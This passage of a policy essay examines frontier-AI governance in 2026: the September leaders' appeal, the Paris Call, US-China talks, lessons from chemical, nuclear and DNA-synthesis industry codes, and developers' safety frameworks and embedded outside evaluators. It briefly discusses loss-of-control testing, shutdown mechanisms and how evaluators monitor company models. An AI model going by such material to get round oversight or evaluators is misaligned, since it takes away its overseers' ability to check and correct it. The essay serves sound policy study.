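- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

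Newspapers have counted the signatories differently. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the appeal, gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) mistakenly gives the number of leaders as the number of countries.

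Reports also disagree about France. The official list published at the launch includes no French leader, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts France among the absent, along with Britain, the United States and China. Other leaders can still add their names, so a later report that includes France may be correct.

The twenty countries extend beyond Western allies. They include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation. The divided supply chain has evidently not stopped states on both sides from asking for the same safety measures. The September group is mostly a new coalition. Only nine of its twenty members had signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, and the other eighteen signatories, including Japan, South Korea, India and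 the United Kingdom, were absent.

The appeal is vague on points that the Seoul ministers had started to specify. It mentions capability thresholds but does not name one. As Hindustan Times notes, it creates neither an agency nor a mandatory testing regime. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass one.

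Canada's response shows that signing committed a government only loosely. Prime Minister Mark Carney had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, his AI minister pointed to domestic plans to regulate chatbots and to a $150 million investment in safer AI research led by Yoshua Bengio (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

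The appeal gave the idea of an international institution official backing from four continents outside Europe. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed it. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But the comparison doesn't fit a coalition of middle powers well, because the United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the IAEA.

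### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together a different mix of participants, mostly by video. About fifty political leaders, researchers and company executives discussed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose stated aim is AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

Six states signed the AI safety declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The French presidency's list in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* matches the Canadian prime minister's list in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, possibly because Japan's prime minister attended the meeting.

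The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's research group. The Canadian technology site BetaKit pointed out that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

The British and Japanese prime ministers, the leader of Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended but did not sign. The EU was not on the list of participants, although it makes binding AI law for three of the six signatory states. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi,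 stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to the same report. Her remark may hint at why Japan did not sign, but both governments seem to have taken the meeting seriously.

The signatories promised more than the September leaders had. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color gives the most detailed account:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models. It will cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control.
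- They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and study whether they need a new international mechanism for this.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and have a way to shut a model down.
- Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

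The repository is the most useful of these. If developers report results in the same format, a government or customer can compare two models without relying on each company's own description. The repository would also give companies a modest reason to join, since those whose results appear there can show buyers that others have checked their work. But anyone can read a public repository, so outsiders get most of the benefit without joining.

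The ten companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, but eight of the ten have their headquarters outside the six states that signed. The exceptions are Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada. If OpenAI refused to let an outside expert examine a model, the government with the most power over it would be that of the United States, which has accepted no duty under the text. The European Commission could still act under the EU AI Act, but that law already applied to OpenAI before the meeting.

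The Act also makes it hard to measure what the companies gave up, because any frontier developer that sells in the EU must already assess severe risks and report serious incidents. For these developers, the promises mainly add the standard format, the repository and cooperation outside Europe. They would add more for a company with little European business, which may be one reason that no Chinese developer signed.

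According to ABC Color, the signatories plan to build on the work of the renamed institute network, but only two of the six states, Canada and France, belong to it in their own right. The American, British and Japanese institutes, which have much of the network's experience, work for governments that did not sign. The Paris group therefore depends on outsiders to carry out its central promise. Those governments may well help, as Burnham offered to, but they could also withdraw without breaking a commitment.

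Libnanews notes that the Paris Call contains no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He is right that a voluntary promise can't replace a regulator, but it can produce a shared format that regulators later make compulsory. Whether the call does so is a more realistic test than whether it restrains a company on its own. It has had only a few weeks to produce anything.

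Five of its six member states had also signed the September appeal. France was the only new one, and fifteen of the September countries did not join. Its three-part membership list is therefore weaker evidence of momentum than it appears. Both texts are open to new signatories, but a government that has signed one has no obligation to join the other.

| | Seoul ministerial statement | Institute network | Council of Europe convention | September call, at launch | Paris Call, at launch |
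|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Member | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| France | Signed | Member | Through the EU | No | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Member | Signed | No | Attended only |
| Japan | Signed | Member | Signed | No | Attended only |
| United States | Signed | Member | Signed | No | Attended only |
| China | No | No | No | No | No |

Canada is the only state that has joined all five in its own name. Britain's position is the strangest, because it hosted the first summit and has one of the strongest testing institutes but has not joined three of the broad statements since the start of 2025. It may be saving its influence for the G20, or avoiding texts that Washington dislikes.

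### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

China is missing from every column of that table, and the only talks that include both leading AI powers are bilateral. US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement was one sentence long and had no means of checking compliance, but it recorded a shared position that later officials could cite.

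The exchanges of September and November 2026 covered more subjects and were less formal. In September the two governments discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents. VOA reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November, as the presidents prepared to meet again. The governments also discussed human control of military decisions, but no written statement mentioned it.

That omission matters more than it would between allies. Without a text, each side can remember a different promise. "Military decisions" could mean the launch of nuclear weapons, as in 2024, or every attack by an armed drone, and the two armed forces would have to make very different changes depending on which was meant. Negotiators may have had good reasons to leave the point unwritten, since a spoken understanding lets them find out whether the other side will discuss a subject, and neither president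 has to defend it at home. But other states can't join an unwritten understanding, and a later president may not know what was agreed.

An incident channel would be more useful, even if it never became a standard. If a Chinese developer's AI agents accidentally broke into an American network, a quick explanation could stop Washington from treating the break-in as an attack by the Chinese state. Both governments would benefit from that, whatever they think of AI regulation. The channel wouldn't require either government to slow a developer down, which probably makes it easier to agree on but less effective at preventing such accidents.

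### Begin with two powers or with the willing?

The governments and researchers who want binding rules on frontier AI disagree about whether the United States and China should come first or last.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that is the purest version of the case for having the United States and China lead. They want to prevent anyone from building an AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. The draft would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check what their owners use them for. An executive council of the two countries would lead the coalition, and other states would join it.

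The main argument for having the United States and China agree on rules first is that their rules would cover most of the computing power used for AI. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had recorded, and China about 15 percent, so a rule agreed by the two governments could reach about nine-tenths of the recorded total. These figures are rough, because the database covers only part of the world's computing power and a cluster in one country may serve a company from another.

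That difference in coverage can outweigh a large difference in the odds of agreement. Suppose all the other states were certain to agree on a rule, which would cover 10 percent. An equally strict American-Chinese rule would cover 90 percent, so even with only a 12 percent chance of success, it would cover more on average (10.8 percent). Nobody knows the real odds, though, and a failed attempt produces no rule. The two attempts are also alternatives in this calculation, but diplomats can pursue both.

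The two leaders would also largely avoid the free-rider problem that keeps Barrett's groups small, because each hosts enough frontier development to benefit from its own restraint. Neither would have to worry much about a third country overtaking it, provided they could stop chips from reaching developers elsewhere.

Supporters of starting with willing governments reply that the United States and China will not soon let foreign inspectors into their data centres when they can't even get an emergency channel working. Trump attacked international control in his UN speech, but the talks show that he doesn't oppose every deal with Beijing. Still, neither government has accepted a limit on its own developers in any text so far. A coalition of middle powers could start at once, learn how to test models and report incidents, and have a working system ready when an accident changes minds in Washington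 or Beijing.

History gives some support to both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting their own missiles in November 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. They did not need to trust each other, because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. AI chips are much harder to count, though large data centres and their power supplies are visible from above. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, also often cited as a precedent, is less relevant than it looks, because the two powers agreed mostly on what other states would give up, while an AI agreement would have to start with the leading AI states' own companies.

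Canada led the best-known attempt to establish a rule without waiting for the great powers. In December 1997, 122 states, not including the United States, Russia or China, signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 eventually joined, and open international trade in the mines nearly stopped, even among many states outside the treaty. But Russia kept its mines and later invaded Ukraine. In 2025, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty so that they could defend their borders. Three of those five signed the September appeal on AI. Middle powers can evidently spread a rule widely without the great powers, but they will abandon it if an outsider's weapons frighten them.

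The middle-power case is also weaker for frontier models than for landmines. Each state that gave up its mines removed some of the danger to its own civilians, whatever Russia did. If Norway banned dangerous training runs, it would remove almost no danger, because nobody was planning one there.

Middle powers would therefore have to rely on their markets or their place in the chip supply chain. The twenty September countries produce roughly 15 percent of the world's economic output, or about a quarter if the whole EU is included, and the six Paris states produce about 7 percent. A rule on models sold in the larger group's markets could influence a developer. The signatories' place in the chip supply chain gives them less leverage at present. Of the five governments that Belfield's plan for controlling chip exports needs, only the Netherlands was an original signatory of either text.

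Carney has suggested an intermediate option, naming the United States, China, France and Canada as the countries at the front of AI development and saying they must "join forces" (Yeni Şafak, *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*). Including France and Canada would add little computing power, but it might still help, because both have their own developers and could propose a text that the United States and China would not want to accept from each other. It would not make Washington or Beijing more willing to sign.

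Some campaigners think this argument wastes time. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the September appeal, arguing that a world agreement takes years to negotiate. He told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing European law and laws against hacking. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies immediately and to bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Both have a point about speed, since countries can pass national laws without foreign consent. But a small country that closes its market alone loses more than the developer does, so Aguirre's plan works far better if a large group acts together, which again raises the question of who should be in that group.

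Whether a small group should start first depends on the rule. Common testing methods and incident reports become useful with a handful of competent members, and developers can follow them without falling behind, so those willing to adopt them have no reason to wait. The group would do well to include Britain and Japan, whose institutes could do much of the work. A rule that stops or delays development at a threshold needs both the United States and China. Without either country, it would cover almost none of the training it is meant to stop, and with only one, it would give the other a chance to take the lead. Middle powers can draft such a rule and argue for it, but they can't make it effective by adopting it first.

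### The groups on the four measures

None of these groups has provoked a rival set of safety rules, but this is only limited reassurance because their texts so far contain very few requirements specific enough for another government to contradict.

| Group | Who joined | Frontier development covered | Have the rules weakened? | Rival safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement | 27 states and the EU | Most of it, on paper, while Washington supported the plan | Yes: the shared thresholds never appeared | None |
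| Institute network | Nine states and the EU, unchanged at the end of 2025 | Potentially most of it, but members have no common power over releases | No common rule to weaken; joint tests became more ambitious | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Ten signatories on the first day and more since; no ratifications in the first year | Little, because parties may treat private developers more lightly | Negotiators softened them before adoption | None |
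| September call | 20 states and the Commission president at launch | Very little through the states | Too early to judge; it set no thresholds | None |
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies at launch | Very little through the states; a large part through OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily | Too early to judge | None |
| American-Chinese exchanges | Two states, with no way for others to join | About 90 percent of recorded computing power, if they agreed on a rule | No written rule on developers yet | None |

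## What earlier industry codes achieved

The ten companies that signed the Paris Call were not legally required to. Firms in other dangerous industries have also adopted common rules before any law required them to, and some of these codes are old enough that researchers have measured whether the firms became safer. The results range from large improvements to none, depending largely on what happened to companies that ignored the rules.

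### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, required its members to adopt a code called Responsible Care.

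*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code with more than a hundred management practices but no pollution targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much, and it could comply by using less office paper. Each year it graded its own progress. The industry association could expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

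King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with what was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

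Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the code began, and in the main comparisons they improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up members' improvement and weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

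The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that non-members were also achieving. Some of the improvement may still have come from pressure on the whole industry. EPA (2016) points out that a threat of regulation applies to every polluter, so differences between participants and others tend to disappear over time.

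*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study with more years of data, reached a more negative conclusion. It examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because dirtier companies may be more eager to join, the study used factors that predict membership but don't directly affect a plant's emissions, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the gap equaled roughly four years of the average decline.

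The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, or about 15 percent if the starting rate was the same. Both estimates favour the code, but they differ so much that its real effect is very uncertain.

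Companies' incentives plausibly explain the difference between pollution and accidents. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and kill its own workers, so managers want to know how other companies prevent one. Pollution mostly harms people outside the plant, and a company can join the code, change nothing, and free ride on the reputation of members that do change. Sharing good practice therefore helps prevent accidents but does little to reduce pollution.

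### Adding outside inspectors

Critics had doubted the industry's self-assessments from the start. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and few of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated its experiment in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

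From 2005, all members had to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Two studies found no sign that this fixed the weakness King and Lenox had identified. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

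The auditors certified companies' management practices, which probably explains much of this. A plant could have excellent procedures and still emit as much as before. Better inspection can only reveal breaches of a code's requirements, and Responsible Care had very few requirements about pollution itself.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The American nuclear industry built a much stricter system. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident stopped the industry's expansion for about three decades, even for utilities that had run their plants well. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

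US nuclear utilities shared financial risk as well as a reputation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than a plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that the utilities understood it only after Three Mile Island.

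The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes how the inspections worked around 2010:

- About 20 people examined each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only.
- They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and one or two more reviewing what they had found.
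- INPO gave the site a grade from 1 (the best) to 5, which meant that it had to shut down. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.
- Once a year INPO's president revealed every site's grade to the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

INPO's grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see the grades and charged top-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had tried.

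INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The owner did too little to fix these problems, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

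American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and researchers can't compare members with non-members because every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO. Serious problems also went unnoticed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO's nor the government's inspectors had caught. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, counted 14 near misses at American plants in 2010.

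INPO keeps its reports secret because it believes publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. This is reasonable, but the public loses information when a regulator relies on secret reports. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that in about 12 cases over two years the NRC had not published a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was replacing its own inspections with INPO's, though the NRC had cut one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

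The system now has to bring in companies that did not experience the Three Mile Island accident. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for much larger reactors. More may still join, since most of these firms have no reactors running yet and INPO was talking to many other newcomers. The NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which the newcomers have yet to demonstrate.

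### Companies that screen DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly sell someone the parts of a dangerous virus. In November 2009 the five largest suppliers, which had 80 percent of the market, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (*Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009). Its members compare every gene ordered with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

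The consortium has grown from five members to more than two dozen, but its market share does not seem to have grown. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, later also estimated that share at 80 percent and concluded that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. The true figure could be quite different, because this conclusion assumes that no supplier outside the consortium screens and that members' share of orders matches their share of sales. Even 95 percent coverage would leave a serious gap, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

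Consortium membership does not guarantee that screening works either. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including some members, and 36 sent the fragments. Defenders of the industry replied that the buyers were legitimate researchers, whom suppliers are allowed to serve. This is a fair point about checking customers, but a supplier that does not recognise a dangerous sequence has no reason to look more closely at the buyer.

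Screening also has to keep up with new technology. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognised many of them. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening under a rule that the members had written in 2009 and never revised would have missed far more.

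Companies that don't screen orders save money, and the saving matters more as DNA gets cheaper. If checking an order takes $5 of staff time, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $500 gene but 7 percent to the cost of a $70 one. Many customers have no reason to pay the difference, since the danger falls on other people. Members get some commercial benefit from the consortium's name, but only with buyers who care about screening. GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis Services*, for example, advertises the company as a "screening-verified" member.

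Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in 2025. In May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, but his officials missed the deadline. *Competitive Compliance*, a February 2026 paper from the think tank AEI, still described screening by the major companies as voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require suppliers in the EU market to screen.

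### What a voluntary core needs

Companies usually start a code because they share a reputation. Jennifer Nash, who studied American trade associations, found that they imposed environmental codes in industries the public considered unsafe or unable to control themselves. But a trade association can also protect a reputation with advertising. King and Lenox warn that Responsible Care may have worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike. The nuclear utilities had a stronger reason to reduce the danger itself, because they would all have to help pay for an accident.

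The oil spill commission cites research that attributes Responsible Care's successes more to peer pressure than to formal penalties, since executives could embarrass colleagues from lagging companies at industry meetings. INPO also relies on embarrassment, but nuclear executives see grades from inspectors who have spent two weeks in the plant, whereas chemical executives mostly saw companies' reports on themselves. Peer pressure can therefore replace some formal penalties, but only if the peers have reliable information.

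Inspections also work better when companies are penalized for failing them. Responsible Care's auditors could deny a company its certificate, but this was a much weaker penalty than the higher insurance premium or government shutdown that a nuclear utility could face. Unlike an insurer or a regulator, a trade association also finds it difficult to punish companies, because its members are rivals and competition law limits what rivals may agree to do to one another.

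The nuclear industry also benefited from having only 26 utilities and from government regulation of electricity, which limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety rarely lost customers to one that spent less. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely, and no insurer can make all of them pay for one company's accident. The standards body that some of them are planning would have to create comparable pressure or get a government to do so.

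### Do codes delay laws or keep out rivals?

The oil industry provides the best evidence that companies use voluntary standards to delay laws. The American Petroleum Institute, which writes the industry's technical standards and also lobbies for it, spent years opposing a federal rule that would have made offshore operators adopt a complete safety management system, preferring voluntary practices. The United States introduced such a requirement in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and almost two decades after Britain introduced a similar one. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

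Electric utilities used a voluntary plan in much the same way for coal ash, the toxic waste from their power stations. They had opposed regulation, and the EPA did not go ahead with it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

Other codes have existed alongside new laws or helped shape them. American regulators introduced strict rules on preventing chemical accidents in 1992, while Responsible Care was still new. The US government issued its first guidance on DNA screening in 2010, a year after the consortium's protocol, and AEI notes that the two are closely similar. A code seems most likely to delay a law when officials treat the companies' promise as a reason not to write one. The risk is smaller when the code produces tests and records that officials can later make compulsory.

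There is less evidence that these codes kept out smaller rivals. Nearly nine in ten of the chemical companies in King and Lenox's study never joined Responsible Care, and they kept selling chemicals. DNA suppliers outside the consortium even have a cost advantage. INPO comes closer to being a barrier, because a new operator might struggle to get insurance without joining. Aalo's complaint about rules made for large reactors is also plausible. But each utility's contribution depends on how many reactors it owns, so a small operator pays less.

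The burden on small firms could grow once a voluntary code becomes law, because they can no longer stay out. AEI argues that uniform screening standards would support innovation and prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies steer the rules to their own advantage. Uniform rules can still favour large companies if compliance costs every firm the same amount. IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, has removed part of that cost for DNA screening by offering a free tool since 2024, so a small supplier that uses it pays mainly for staff to follow up suspicious orders.

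## AI developers that have bound themselves together

The broadest code among frontier AI developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would describe the safeguards for keeping its models below the thresholds and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. If safeguards could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The companies had to publish this in a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, though they could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

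Four more companies joined later: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. The eight without one included Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories. METR's count was still twelve in December 2025.

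The frameworks also vary in quality. In a December 2025 paper, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best framework scored 35 percent and the worst 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Most of the frameworks did not specify a numerical level of acceptable risk or the capability at which the company would pause development, although the Seoul promise centered on thresholds.

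Nobody has the job of deciding whether a company has kept its promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model several weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, so neither side could prove its case.

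### The Frontier Model Forum

A smaller group of developers was already working together in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse AI systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members can withhold these reports from outsiders, and each new member adds another source, so this benefit should attract other developers. But the Forum publishes little about what its members report, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that finds an embarrassing flaw in its own model warns its rivals.

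Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to detect Chinese developers that trained models on the output of American models. It added that uncertainty about competition law limited what the three companies told each other. They lose customers when others copy their models, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate that they would not have for every safety problem.

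### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A version from October 2024 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe is serious. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

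Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also thought that no single company could achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign state.

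A company might reason this way if, for example, it is two months ahead of its rival and the safeguards for its next model would take three months to build. If it waits and the rival does not, the rival releases an equally dangerous model after two months, without the safeguards. The company has then delayed the danger by two months and lost its lead. If both wait three months, both models have safeguards and neither company loses its position.

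This is a strong argument against relying on one company to pause, but a weaker defence of the new condition. A developer with a long lead can wait without falling behind, but the condition is not met in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause first.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The old policy was meant to set off such alarms. Anthropic's new policy relies instead on regular public reports about the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals. Defenders can reasonably argue that a modest promise the company will keep is better than a strict one it would abandon under pressure. But the strict promise was also Anthropic's main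 evidence that a commercial developer could bind itself, and other companies had copied parts of its framework.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both companies remained signatories of the Seoul commitments. Each company writes its own framework, so it can weaken its rules without leaving the group or getting the other members' consent.

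### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match that commitment. Admitting evaluators takes staff time and risks embarrassment, but a company can keep developing its next model while they work. It is therefore probably easier for a company to make this commitment alone than to commit alone to a pause.

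Outside testers used to see mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, and it has since become one of OpenAI's assessors, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion. The attack does support its argument, however.

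Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. Anthropic pays for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR followed on 15 October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was also working as an evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later. Its terms are noticeably tighter:

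| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six people for four months), Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Subject | The level of risk, incidents and company practices | A defined set of questions for each assessor |
| Internal tools | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, data and records; no access to the company's internal messaging |
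| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who lacks prior approval |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information set in advance | In Apollo's case, OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes Anthropic's arrangement with METR. METR's team can't see customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the models' design. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report, it can say so publicly.

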